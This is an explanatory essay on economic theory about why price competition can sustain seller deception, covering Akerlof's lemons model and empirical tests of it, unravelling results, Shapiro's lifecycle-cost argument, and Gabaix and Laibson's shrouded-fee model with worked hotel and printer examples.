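# Why market competition can sustain rather than eliminate deception

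## Why competition is expected to drive out dishonest sellers

Economists usually expect competition to keep sellers honest. A shop that cheats its customers has rivals down the street, the customers can leave, and the rivals have every reason to tell them why they should. Since 1970, though, theorists have described a number of markets in which sellers compete hard, earn little or nothing, and go on deceiving their customers all the same. Those results are easiest to follow as exceptions to the optimistic argument, which rests on four premises:

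1. Buyers notice a deception or, when a seller keeps quiet about something, assume the worst.
2. An honest seller can show that it is honest.
3. A rival who exposes a deception wins the deceived customers.
4. A cheat loses more in future sales than it gains today.

The argument can still hold when one premise fails if another makes up for it. If some buyers are too trusting for premise 1 to be true, a rival may correct their beliefs, as in premise 3. If nobody can prove quality before the sale, sellers may still maintain it to win repeat business. An explanation of lasting deception therefore has to show why these other safeguards fail too.

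### What counts as deception

In markets, deception occurs when a seller profits from a buyer's false belief, having either caused it or knowingly left it uncorrected. A bad bargain is not deceptive if the buyer has no false belief.

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement he believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A seller can therefore deceive without lying, either by keeping silent or by making only true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a palter. A seller can also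 lie without deceiving anyone, if nobody believes the lie.

A seller can conceal a fact without deceiving the buyer. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken. If a buyer knows she lacks a fact and offers less for that reason, a seller who withholds it has left her ignorant but has not deceived her. Philosophers disagree about whether a seller who notices a buyer's mistake and does not correct it has deceived her. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief, but Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, writing in 1977, also counted allowing someone to go on believing it. The wider definition is more useful for markets, because the buyer is often already mistaken about a hidden fee and the seller does not need to say anything false.

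Exploiting a weak will need not involve deception either. A smoker who knows what cigarettes do and buys them anyway has no false belief for the tobacconist to profit from. The distinction is less clear when people misjudge their own weakness. If a gym sells a yearly membership to someone it knows will come only four times, it profits from the buyer's false belief about how often they will go, and that falls under the definition. A high price alone does not, as with a $9 bottle of water that has the price on the label.

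Deception is harder to identify when the seller says nothing false. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, describe an offer from the bank Chase of 0 percent interest on balances transferred from another card. The offer was true, but the fine print let the bank put each payment towards the balance with the lowest rate first, so new purchases could go on collecting interest at the higher rate until the customer had cleared the old debt. Customers who took the advert to mean that the card was cheap to shop with were mistaken, and the bank profited from their mistake. The bank deceived them if it knew that they read the offer this way.

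Whether a fee on page 20 of a contract is deceptive depends on what buyers believe when they sign and what the seller knows about those beliefs. If most buyers think there is no such fee and the seller counts on that, the fee is deceptive even though the contract discloses it. It isn't deceptive if buyers assume there will be some such fee, so the same contract can deceive one customer and not another. Similarly, selling an unhealthy snack with its sugar content on the front to someone who knows what sugar does is not deceptive unless the packaging has led the buyer to think the snack is healthy.

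### Two kinds of buyer, and prices that fall to cost

Economists who study hidden fees build their models around that difference between customers. A hidden fee is a later charge that some buyers ignore when they choose a seller. Unless someone points out the fee, a naive buyer compares sellers only by the headline price, which is the price shown at the moment of choice. A sophisticated buyer expects the fee and allows for it, even without knowing its exact size. The two are easy to confuse in survey results. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. This shows widespread ignorance of the cost, but not how many owners were naive, because a sophisticated buyer could lack the figure and still assume that ink would be expensive.

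The other basic notion is equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can gain by changing only their own behaviour, given what they believe. A market can settle into a bad equilibrium. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives an example in which a buyer ignores whatever a salesman tells him, and the salesman, knowing this, tells him nothing useful. Neither can do better by changing alone. Milgrom thought this equilibrium unnatural because no sensible buyer would ignore precise and relevant information, so he also required the buyer to respond in his own interest to any report the salesman might make.

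Price competition pushes a seller's total revenue per customer down to cost. Suppose two sellers offer identical lamps that cost $50 each to supply. If both charge $60, either can take the whole market by charging $59, the other can answer with $58, and the undercutting stops only at $50, where profit is zero. (Economists count an ordinary return on capital as a cost, so a seller can stay in business with zero profit.) Sarver (2024), in the lecture slides *Shrouded Attributes*, asks students, "competition eliminates consumer exploitation, right?", and answers that this is wrong. A seller making zero profit may still be dishonest, because a low headline price and a high hidden fee can add up to cost just as one honest price can. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel, for example, sells a $100 room for $80 and earns the other $20 on extras.

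### How silence comes to mean the worst

The best support for the first two premises is a result economists call unravelling. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom both published versions of it in 1981.

Suppose four sellers offer batteries that last 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours. Buyers value a battery at $1 an hour. They cannot tell the batteries apart, but they know that the four kinds are equally common. Each seller can print the true life on the packet at no cost or leave it off, but the law forbids printing a false figure. If all four leave it off, buyers will pay the average value, $25. The seller of the 40-hour battery can get $40 by printing the figure. Buyers will then pay only $20 for a blank packet, the average value of the other three batteries.

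| Batteries in blank packets | What buyers pay for a blank packet | Who discloses next | Gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours | $25 | 40-hour seller | $15 |
| 10, 20 and 30 hours | $20 | 30-hour seller | $10 |
| 10 and 20 hours | $15 | 20-hour seller | $5 |
| 10 hours | $10 | nobody | none |

The seller of a 20-hour battery at first prefers to stay silent, because a blank packet sells for $25 and an honestly labeled one for only $20. It discloses once the sellers of longer-lasting batteries have done so, because buyers then expect less from a blank packet. After the 20-hour seller discloses too, buyers can infer that a blank packet holds a 10-hour battery, and they pay accordingly.

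The rounds are only a way to explain the argument. Buyers in Grossman's model have no experience with the seller and do all the reasoning at once. If a seller of boxed apples promises "at least six", they conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

Milgrom's general proof is short. Let θ be the quality of the product, x the facts that the salesman holds, and r(x) what he chooses to report. He could always have reported everything, so his report must leave buyers with an estimate at least as high as the full facts would have given them:

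E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

Averaged over all the facts the salesman might have held, both sides equal E[θ], the average quality overall, because buyers who understand his strategy are right on average. Since one side never exceeds the other and their averages are equal, the two sides must be equal throughout. Buyers therefore learn from the report everything that bears on quality. Milgrom calls the attitude that produces this result "extreme skepticism".

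Grossman's proof has only one seller. He regarded the case with free entry as fairly obvious and spent more effort on a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, and who still ends up telling the truth. Buyers' suspicion forces the disclosure, and rivalry has little to do with it. This makes the result stronger than an argument from competition, but it also means that adding competitors does not obviously restore disclosure when buyers are not suspicious enough.

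The argument also requires that claims be easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a box holds ten oranges, but no third party could verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world (Grossman's example). Where quality is hard to describe but failure is easy to see, a guarantee can replace disclosure, as when a lawyer charges $10,000 for a win but only $1,000 for a loss. Buyers must also know that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom admits that his model in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers can do. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, say five out of twenty. The salesman then reports the five most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five, so he isn't fooled but learns much less than he would from all twenty.

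All these buyers know to ask about battery life. A naive buyer who has never thought about it infers nothing when a packet doesn't mention it, so the seller whose battery lasts 10 hours can leave the figure off without raising that buyer's suspicion.

### Shapiro's argument for exposing high prices

If a buyer doesn't ask what a machine will cost over its lifetime, a rival seller may raise the question. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in a 1995 article on the US Supreme Court's 1992 judgment against Kodak. The dispute concerned an aftermarket, the market for the parts, service and supplies that a customer needs after buying a machine. Kodak argued that it had no power to overcharge for parts because customers would stop buying its equipment. According to FindLaw's *Information Costs, Lifecycle Costs, Switching Costs, and Lock-In*, the Court saw little reason to assume, without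 evidence, that buyers accurately work out a machine's lifetime cost.

In the passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote, Shapiro replied that manufacturers have a motive to do the calculation for buyers. Suppose that a printer costs $100 to make and a cartridge $10. Every maker sells cartridges at $20, and competition has pushed the price of the printer down to $50. At $20 each, the typical owner buys five cartridges, so each maker takes in $150 per customer, spends $150 and makes no profit. At $10 each, the owner would have bought eight. If the three extra cartridges would have been worth $45 to her and cost $30 to make, the high price of ink destroys $15 of value per customer.

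One manufacturer now sells its printer for $110 and its cartridges for $10 each, and advertises that the printer and eight cartridges cost $190 in total, compared with $210 for any other brand. The owner spends $40 more than before but gets $45 more in value, a gain of $5. The manufacturer earns $10 on each customer, where it used to earn nothing. Together, these gains equal the $15 that was being wasted. Manufacturers therefore have, in Shapiro's words, "a direct incentive to eliminate even the small inefficiency" that comes from badly informed buyers.

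This argument gives the third premise a mechanism, which depends on the advertisement. The buyer has to notice it, believe it, and then prefer the firm that placed it. Gabaix and Laibson dispute the last step because a customer who has learned about the overpriced extras may prefer to stay with the seller of the cheap machine and avoid the extras.

According to the OECD's *Competition Issues in Aftermarkets* (2017), a background paper for competition authorities, Shapiro also argued that competition over equipment will tend to return any overcharge on parts to buyers as a discount on the machine, so lasting injury to consumers is "likely to be rare". In the printer example, that discount is the missing $50. Here he allows that buyers may be mistaken about the price of ink and claims only that the mistake costs them little. Even if he is right about the average customer, everyone gets the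 discount, while only those who buy the ink pay the overcharge. The same paper describes an opposing school, which holds that firms will overcharge customers already locked in to a machine even if they were well informed and the equipment market was competitive.

Defenders of the optimistic view add that not every buyer has to be alert. *Competition Issues in Aftermarkets* (2017), a note to the OECD from its business advisory committee, BIAC, restates the argument that a large enough group of informed buyers forces sellers to compete on total cost, which also benefits uninformed buyers. The note adds that this holds only if sellers cannot charge buyers differently according to how much they know. A hidden fee that informed buyers can avoid violates this condition, because it lets sellers charge uninformed buyers more.

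### Where the premises give way

The fourth premise, about future sales, goes back to a model that Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler published in 1981. According to *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), sellers in this model keep quality high to earn future profits, which they expect because future prices will exceed the cost of supplying one more unit. This fits awkwardly with the lamp-seller's kind of price competition, because a firm that makes no profit on its next sale gives up nothing if the customer goes elsewhere.

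Premise 4 is doubtful wherever reputation is weak because margins are thin, customers seldom return, or word of cheating does not spread. Premise 2 fails in George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Owners of good cars cannot prove that their cars are good, so buyers offer all sellers the same price and the good cars leave the market. Hidden fees undermine premise 1, because naive buyers infer nothing from a seller's silence, and premise 3, because a firm that explains the fees to them may not win their business. Obfuscation, which means making offers needlessly hard to understand or compare, undermines only premise 1. It can work even on suspicious buyers if finding the better offer takes more effort than the saving is worth.

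## Hidden quality and the market for lemons

Owners of good and bad used cars can all claim that their cars are good. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed how this affects the whole market. He supposed that people who buy a new car do not know whether it is a lemon, but have a good idea after driving it for a while. Because buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones, the owners of good cars leave the market, a process called adverse selection. Akerlof offered this as a reason why a car loses so much value on leaving the showroom, which people usually attribute to the joy of owning something new. When Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described the article as probably the most important in its field.

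### How a whole market can disappear

Let x be the quality of a car, measured by its value to its owner in thousands of dollars. (Akerlof's example has no currency.) Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Buyers value a car at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If everyone could see x and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold.

Now suppose that only the owner knows x. At a price p of up to 2, owners will sell only cars that are worth p or less to them. The cars on offer therefore range from 0 to p and have an average quality of p/2, which makes the average one worth

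1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer. This is less than p, so nobody buys. A price above 2 brings out every car, but the average car is then worth only 1.5 to a buyer, and again nobody buys.

Buyers might begin by offering $1,500, the average car's value to them if every owner sold. Owners who value their cars at more than $1,500 withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only $1,125 to a buyer. When buyers lower their offer to $1,125, more owners withdraw, and the offer falls to about $844. Each step cuts the price by a quarter, and the process does not stop at any price above zero.

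How far a market shrinks depends on the numbers. Suppose that the worst car is worth a to its owner, and that buyers value any car at k times what it is worth to its owner. The average quality on offer at price p is (a + p)/2, and buyers who compete for cars will bid the price up to what that average is worth to them:

p = k(a + p)/2, which gives p = ka/(2 − k).

If this price is higher than the best car's worth to its owner, or if k is more than 2, every car sells.

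| What cars are worth to their owners | What buyers will pay for known quality | Market price | Cars that sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $2,000 | 1.5 times as much | none | none |
| $500 to $2,000 | 1.2 times as much | $750 | one in six |
| $500 to $2,000 | 1.5 times as much | $1,500 | two in three |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 1.5 times as much | $2,250 | all |
| $0 to $2,000 | 2.2 times as much | $2,200 | all |

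Hidden quality does the most damage where quality varies widely and buyers value the goods only a little more than sellers do. In the third row, all but the best third of the cars sell, and each unsold car would have been worth between $750 and $1,000 more to a buyer than to its owner.

### The cost of dishonesty

Akerlof argued that much of the harm done by dishonest sellers comes from the honest trades they prevent, because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". Adding up what customers overpaid leaves out this loss. In his example, the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, but no cars are sold, so the loss averages $500 per car. A regulator who counted complaints would find none, because no buyer has been cheated.

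Buyers also work to protect themselves. Akerlof, who worked on the paper partly in India, described housewives picking through rice from the local bazaar to remove stones that someone had deliberately added and that matched the grains in color and shape.

Adverse selection can occur without anyone lying, and the buyer can be the one with hidden information. Akerlof's main example after cars was medical insurance for Americans over 65. He asked why the price doesn't rise to match the risk, and answered that applicants know more about their health than the insurer does. A higher premium puts off the healthier ones, which raises the average cost of insuring those who remain. He cited a 1956 survey of 2,809 families in which 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. These figures fit the theory but don't establish it, because retirement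 could account for part of the drop. Most medical insurance was group insurance, which Akerlof noted was generally tied to having a job.

### Buyers who are right on average

Nobody in Akerlof's market is naive. Buyers know that lemons are common and pay accordingly. In the third row of the table, a buyer who pays $1,500 may get a car worth $750 or $2,250 to her, and on average buyers get what they pay for. A seller who doesn't mention a bad gearbox therefore doesn't deceive her, and she wouldn't believe him if he swore it was perfect. The owners of good cars lose, because buyers wouldn't believe them either, even though they would be telling the truth.

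The result changes if buyers are too trusting. Suppose that in the first example they assume, whatever the price, that the cars on offer are as good as cars in general. They pay $1,500, and three quarters of owners sell. The average car sold is worth $750 to its old owner and $1,125 to its new one, so buyers lose an average of $375 each while sellers gain $750. If sellers know about the mistake and don't correct it, they are deceiving buyers, and the deception sustains a market that wary buyers would abandon. Each sale produces an average net gain of $375, because cars go to people who value them more, but sellers receive all of that gain plus the $375 that buyers lose. Warning these buyers would end both their losses and the trade, unless sellers had some way to prove quality.

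More competition among sellers does not restore trade in Akerlof's market. If twice as many owners arrive with the same mix of cars, the average quality on offer at any price is still half the price, and buyers still refuse to buy. Cutting the price doesn't help the owner of a good car either, since the owner of a lemon would accept a low price too.

Where sellers can choose their quality, adding competitors may weaken each seller's incentive to improve it. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge goods by a group average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group. Suppose ten farmers contribute equal amounts of grain, which is mixed before sale. If one of them spent $60 to make his crop worth $100 more to buyers, the gain would be shared equally and he would get $10. With a hundred farmers, he would get $1.

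Hidden quality can also protect an incumbent from new rivals. Large banks in Indian cities had prime lending rates of 6 to 10 percent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 and even 50 percent. The moneylenders knew which borrowers would repay. Akerlof argued that a middleman who borrowed in the city and tried to undercut them in the village without that knowledge would be likely to attract the bad risks and lose money.

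### Testing the theory on real cars

If adverse selection is at work, the vehicles people sell should be worse than the ones they keep. Bond tried to test this in 1982 with pickup trucks. Hoffer and Pratt (1987) explain in *Used Vehicles, Lemons Markets, and Used Car Rules* that he used trucks because a 1977 US census survey had recorded their repairs, and no such data existed for cars. Bond compared trucks bought used with trucks that had never changed hands, allowing for age and mileage, and found no significant difference in how often they had needed major engine repairs.

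In 1984, Pratt and Hoffer used the same survey, with more than 13,000 trucks, and reached the opposite conclusion. Trucks bought used within the past year cost significantly more to maintain than all the others. However, Pratt and Hoffer had not controlled for age and mileage. According to Lacko (1986), in *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market*, a staff report to the US Federal Trade Commission, Bond repeated their test with those controls and found no difference among trucks less than ten years old, but higher repair costs for recently traded trucks among the older ones.

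Bond credited dealers' reputations and other market institutions for the good result among younger trucks. Lacko pointed out that the data could not show this, because the same result would appear if sellers knew no more than buyers. To separate the two explanations, he compared cars bought from strangers through newspaper advertisements with cars bought from friends and relatives. A stranger selling one car has no reputation to protect, whereas someone who cheats a friend or relative will face complaints. If sellers have private knowledge, the strangers' cars should therefore be worse. Lacko found evidence of this only for cars over roughly seven years old. Sellers of newer cars seemed to know no more than buyers.

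*The Market for Used Cars* (2002), by Winand Emons and George Sheldon, used better data, following all 1985 cars registered in the Swiss canton of Basle-City up to 1991. The canton inspected every car at fixed intervals and inspected some again because they were for sale, so state inspectors had judged both the cars for sale and a fair sample of all cars.

| Reason for inspection | Inspections | Cars with no defect |
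|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 3,363 | 75.1% |
| Private sale | 165 | 52.7% |
| Sale by a dealer | 1,626 | 83.3% |

The privately sold cars were still worse after Emons and Sheldon allowed for mileage and engine type, although the private-sale figure rests on only 165 inspections. The dealers' better record probably reflects repairs they made before the inspection. Poor quality among traded cars does not prove the theory, because some buyers may knowingly choose a bad car if they mind the trouble less. Emons and Sheldon therefore looked at how soon people resold the used cars they had bought. If buyers who discover a lemon get rid of it early, the chance of a resale should fall the longer they own the car. It did fall by around 37 percent over the first year, but in some versions of the analysis the decline was not statistically significant. Emons and Sheldon concluded that the lemons problem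 existed but was not widespread.

Prices can also be used to test for adverse selection. Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, did this at a dealers' auction in the summer of 1989. Dealers who also sell new cars tend to send more of their trade-ins to auction, good and bad together, whereas used-car dealers are choosier about what they keep. The new-car dealers' cars should therefore sell for more, and Emons and Sheldon report that Genesove found evidence of adverse selection. A later study of Chevrolet Corvettes on eBay, by Adams, Hosken and Newberry, found none.

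The largest estimate of the damage comes from *Durables and lemons* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which linked Danish national registers of cars, incomes and wealth from 1992 to 2009 and fitted a model of when households buy and sell. The "lemons penalty" is the gap between what the average car of a given kind is worth and what dealers pay for one. After one year of ownership, ordinary wear has taken 19 percent off the price of a car, and the penalty takes off another 12 percent of the original price. The penalty falls to 6 percent in the second year and to 2 or 3 percent from the third. In the model, owners sell 5.3 percent of cars within a year, close to the 5.8 percent in the registers, but would sell 80.8 percent if everyone could see quality.

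That last number comes from a simulation and depends on the model being right about why people keep nearly new cars. Blundell and colleagues tested one rival explanation, an ordinary cost of selling, and estimated from the data that this cost was only 0.9 percent of the price. Still, nobody has observed a car market with visible quality, and a jump from 5 to 81 percent is a large result to base on one assumption. The 12 percent penalty also comes from the model, but it is a safer guide to the size of the problem.

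### Why most of these markets survive

Used cars sell in enormous numbers, so Akerlof's example, in which none sell, must leave something out. Its owners sell only if the price is more than the car is worth to them, but real owners also sell because they lose their jobs or want a newer model. Danish households that need cash sell good cars as well as bad ones, which raises the average quality on offer and therefore the price. When Blundell and colleagues cut the variability of lasting income changes in their model to a quarter of its actual level, the first-year penalty rose to more than 20 percent and owners sold fewer than 1 percent of cars in that year. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* (Hendel and Lizzeri, 1999) adds the market for new cars. In its model, some people sell their old cars because they prefer to drive new ones, and the used market never shuts down.

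Other markets survive because someone earns money by identifying good products. In Akerlof's example, a merchant who can recognize a good car and vouch for it could earn up to the difference between its value to a buyer and its value to its owner. Medical licences and school diplomas certify skills, while guarantees and brand names give sellers something to lose. Akerlof warned that these remedies depend on institutions large enough for people to recognize, and that such institutions can gain power of their own.

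Sellers may also be able to prove part of what they know. The unravelling argument assumes that proof costs nothing, while Akerlof's argument assumes that proof is impossible. *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure* (Lewis, 2009) illustrates the cases between these two with an example of three equally common types of car.

| Car | Worth to seller | Worth to buyer |
|---|---|---|
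| Peach | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Apple | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Lemon | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Without proof of quality, buyers would pay $1,800 for a car that could be any of the three, so the peach's owner leaves. Buyers would then pay $1,450, so the apple's owner leaves too, and only lemons sell. If proof costs $400, the peach's owner will buy it and clear $2,100. The apple's owner would clear only $1,400 and still stays out, so the market has only excellent cars and terrible ones.

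Lewis looked for this kind of selective disclosure in 82,538 listings on eBay Motors, where about three quarters of buyers live in a different state from the seller and few can inspect a car before bidding. A tenth photograph was associated with a price about 1.75 percent higher, or roughly $190 on the average car. Sellers with better cars might simply post more photographs, so he also studied dealers who had switched to software that made listings easier to produce. They posted far more photographs than before, and his estimates indicate that the additional photographs raised prices. He argues that photographs have this effect because they define what the seller has agreed to deliver. Most buyers see the car before they pay, and a seller who has misrepresented it has committed fraud.

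Compulsory disclosure has a less encouraging record. Since 1972 Wisconsin had required dealers to tell buyers in writing about any significant defect that reasonable care would reveal. Hoffer and Pratt compared people there who had bought a used pickup within the past year with similar buyers in Iowa, which required only a safety inspection at sale, and Minnesota, which required nothing. Wisconsin's buyers spent slightly more on maintenance, though the difference was not significant, whereas an effective law should have reduced their spending. Lacko found no improvement in the quality of Wisconsin dealers' cars either. This may be partly because dealers know little more about newer cars than their customers do, as his results suggest, and so have few hidden defects to report.

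## Hidden fees that no competitor gains by exposing

A hotel can easily tell its guests what it charges for parking, whereas the owner of a good used car cannot prove that the car is good. Yet in Gabaix and Laibson's model, if enough buyers are naive, no seller gains by revealing a hidden fee, even if revealing it costs nothing and however intense the competition is. This is their reply to Shapiro, who expected an honest rival to advertise its prices and win the overcharged customers.

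Gabaix and Laibson call it shrouding when a firm hides something about its product that it could reveal at almost no cost, and unshrouding when the firm reveals it. Their example is Hewlett-Packard's website in the mid-2000s, where it took more clicks to get from a printer's product page to its cost per printed page than to any other fact about the printer.

### How the model works

Each seller offers a main product at a headline price p and an extra at a fee p̂.

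1. Sellers set both prices, and each decides whether to shroud its fee or advertise it for free.
2. Buyers choose a seller. A share α of them are naive. The rest are sophisticated and correctly work out how high a shrouded fee will be. Anyone who expects a high fee can take steps now to avoid it, at a cost e in money or trouble.
3. Buyers discover the fee, and those who took no steps to avoid it pay.

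The fee cannot exceed a limit p̄, which is higher than e. The limit might be set by law, or it might be the point at which customers would leave or find a last-minute way to avoid the charge. If any seller unshrouds the fee, a fraction λ of the naive buyers notice and then behave like sophisticated buyers towards every seller, including those that kept it hidden.

The model also allows for market power. Let D(x) be the chance that a buyer picks a seller whose offer looks better than its rivals' by x. The average profit per customer is μ = D(0)/D′(0), which is small when a slight price cut attracts many buyers. μ is zero under perfect competition, as with the two lamp sellers.

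Suppose the main product costs c to supply and the extra costs nothing. A seller that shrouds will set its fee at p̄, because sophisticated buyers already expect that and avoid it, while naive buyers will pay. Fees therefore bring in αp̄ per customer on average. If rivals charge a headline price r, the seller's profit is

(p − c + αp̄) × D(r − p).

The seller picks p to make this as large as possible. Since all sellers are alike, they end up at the same price, p = r, which gives

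p = c − αp̄ + μ.

A seller that unshrouds has two options. It can keep the fee at p̄, in which case fewer naive buyers are left to pay it and fee revenue falls to (1 − λ)αp̄. Or it can cut the fee to e, which everyone will pay rather than go to the trouble of avoiding it, so that fees bring in e per customer. (A fee below e makes no sense. The seller could raise it by a dollar and take a dollar off the headline price, which sophisticated buyers would not mind and naive buyers would like.)

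At a given headline price, neither option attracts more customers than the other. Sophisticated buyers bear e on top of that price either way, as a fee or as the trouble of avoiding one, and the remaining naive buyers see only the headline price. The decision therefore depends only on whether αp̄ is larger than e.

Gabaix and Laibson's first proposition follows from this. If α is greater than e/p̄, there is a deceptive equilibrium in which every seller hides the fee, charges the maximum of p̄ and sets the headline price at c − αp̄ + μ. No seller gains by revealing the fee. If α is less than e/p̄, there is an equilibrium in which sellers reveal a fee of e and set the headline price at c − e + μ. Profit per customer is μ in both equilibria.

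The threshold e/p̄ does not depend on market power. If new hotels enter and push μ from $5 to zero, the headline price falls by $5 but the hidden fee does not change.

### The honest hotel with no guests

The hotel that sold a $100 room for $80 had only naive guests. Now suppose that eight guests in ten are naive, so α = 0.8. Competition is perfect, and the room still costs the hotel $100 to supply. The extras cost the hotel nothing, and it can charge up to $20 for them. A guest who thinks ahead can avoid these charges at a cost of $10, for instance by taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking.

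The share of naive guests, 0.8, is above the threshold of 10/20 = 0.5, so the hotels shroud the fee. The headline price is 100 − 0.8 × 20 = $84. Naive guests pay this plus the $20 fee, or $104. Sophisticated guests pay $84 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the fee, for a total burden of $94. The hotel collects 8 × $104 + 2 × $84 = $1,000 from ten guests, which equals the cost of housing them.

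An honest hotel now opens next door, charges $100 with free extras, and advertises its neighbor's hidden fees. A naive guest who sees the advertisement learns that she has been paying $104 at the neighbor and could pay $94 by taking a taxi, so she stays there. To attract her, the honest hotel would have to charge less than $94 and lose more than $6 on her. Guests who miss the advertisement compare $84 with $100 and also choose the neighbor. The honest hotel therefore attracts nobody, and its advertisement helps guests pay less at its rival.

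The outcome is different if only four guests in ten are naive. If all the hotels hid their fees, the headline price would be $92, and the total would come to $112 for naive guests and $102 for sophisticated ones. An honest hotel at $100 could win every sophisticated guest. It could do better by openly charging $91 for the room and $10 for the extras. Sophisticated guests would prefer $101 to $102, naive guests would prefer $91 to $92, and the hotel would make $1 on each of them. Its rivals have to respond, and the market settles at $90 for the room and $10 for the extras. The extras still sell for far more than they cost, but everyone pays $100 in total and nobody takes taxis instead.

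### The curse of debiasing

With eight naive guests in ten, the hotel makes $4 on each naive guest and loses $16 on each sophisticated one. Explaining the fees to a naive guest turns a $4 gain into a $16 loss for the hotel she stays at, and the hotel that explained them earns nothing. Teaching buyers about hidden fees makes them less profitable, so no seller wants to do it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The hotel would rather not have sophisticated guests, but it cannot identify them when they book, and a higher room rate would drive away naive guests too.

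Naive guests subsidize the sophisticated guests' cheap rooms. Compared with a market where everyone pays $100, each naive guest loses $4 and each sophisticated guest gains $6. Among ten guests, the eight naive ones lose $32 in total and the two sophisticated ones gain $12. The $20 difference is the value of the effort the sophisticated guests spent avoiding extras that cost the hotel nothing. In general, this waste is (1 − α)e per buyer, and sophisticated buyers end up p̄ − e better off than naive ones.

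None of this shows up in the hotels' profits, which are zero whether they hide their fees or not.

The waste comes from sophisticated guests, so it grows as more guests become sophisticated, until there are enough of them that hotels stop hiding the fee.

| Share of naive guests | Room rate | Fee | Naive guest pays | Sophisticated guest bears | Waste per guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $20, hidden | $100 | no such guests | $0 |
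| 80% | $84 | $20, hidden | $104 | $94 | $2 |
| 60% | $88 | $20, hidden | $108 | $98 | $4 |
| 40% | $90 | $10, revealed | $100 | $100 | $0 |

*Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (Kosfeld and Schüwer, 2011) examines what this means for public information campaigns. Suppose a campaign reduces the naive share from 80 to 60 percent. The guests who learn about the fees are better off, bearing $98 instead of $104. But the room rate rises by $4 for everyone. Guests who are still naive therefore pay $108, those who already knew about the fees bear $98 instead of $94, and the waste doubles. A campaign that reached twice as many people would end the hidden fees.

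Kosfeld and Schüwer also let sellers guess which buyers are sophisticated. A bank might offer a cheap index fund, with its fee clearly disclosed, only to customers with a degree in finance. The published version of this work, *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* (2017), concludes that education is more likely to make banks treat sophisticated and unsophisticated customers differently than to make them disclose fees fully.

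### Why free advertising does not help

An older explanation for hidden prices is that finding and publishing them costs money. In these search-cost models, every buyer knows the extras exist, so the unravelling argument applies and sellers publish their prices if publishing is cheap. The models therefore predict that hidden fees will fade as communication gets cheaper, so they do not easily explain the buried page on Hewlett-Packard's website.

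In Gabaix and Laibson's model, advertising is already free. Whether an advertisement reaches one naive guest in a hundred or all of them makes no difference, because those it reaches have no reason to move to the hotel that placed it. If advertising costs money, shrouding is easier to sustain. With four naive guests in ten, revealing the fees was worth up to $2 per guest, so under perfect competition a campaign that cost more than $2 for every guest in the market would lose money. When sellers have a lot of market power, each can expect to recover the campaign's cost only from its usual share of customers, so even a cheaper campaign may lose money.

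Shapiro's argument still works for some products. In the earlier printer example, an owner who had thought about the price of ink bought just as many $20 cartridges as one who had not. Informed owners therefore got no subsidy from uninformed ones, and the honest manufacturer won their business. But suppose an informed owner can do her printing at the office. An honest manufacturer selling at cost would charge her $180 for a printer and eight cartridges. She does better with the $50 printer if the money and trouble of doing the same printing elsewhere come to less than $130.

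Gabaix and Laibson turn this comparison into a general test for extras that people can buy more or less of. They divide the subsidy that sophisticated buyers receive from naive ones by the value that sophisticated buyers lose because the extra is overpriced. If an advertisement would reach every naive buyer, shrouding survives when this ratio is at least 1. In the hotel example, the ratio is αp̄/e, which is 1.6 when eight in ten guests are naive and 0.8 when four in ten are. They suggest that researchers calculate the ratio for different markets and see whether firms hide more where it is high. The test applies to each fee separately, so a hotel might disclose its parking fee but hide its phone charges.

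### What happens when the assumptions change

The results depend heavily on buyers being able to avoid the fee. Suppose the hotel adds a compulsory $20 charge. The room rate falls to $80 and every guest pays $100, so no guest subsidizes another and nobody wastes effort avoiding the fee. According to a footnote in Gabaix and Laibson's paper, sellers still shroud the fee as long as some buyers would remain naive after an advertisement. Naive guests are wrong about the price, but an honest hotel would have charged them the same total.

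That reassuring result assumes that everyone needs a room. A guest who values her stay at $90 would not have come if she had known it would cost $100. Exposing the fee would send her home instead of to a competitor, so sellers have another reason to keep quiet. In later models, this also lets them earn lasting profits from deception.

Making a fee easier to avoid can also backfire. If a taxi app reduced e from $10 to $5, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and hotels with four naive guests in ten could go back to hiding their fees. (An AI system that acts for a buyer might lower e in this way, or lower α by spotting fees that its user would have missed.)

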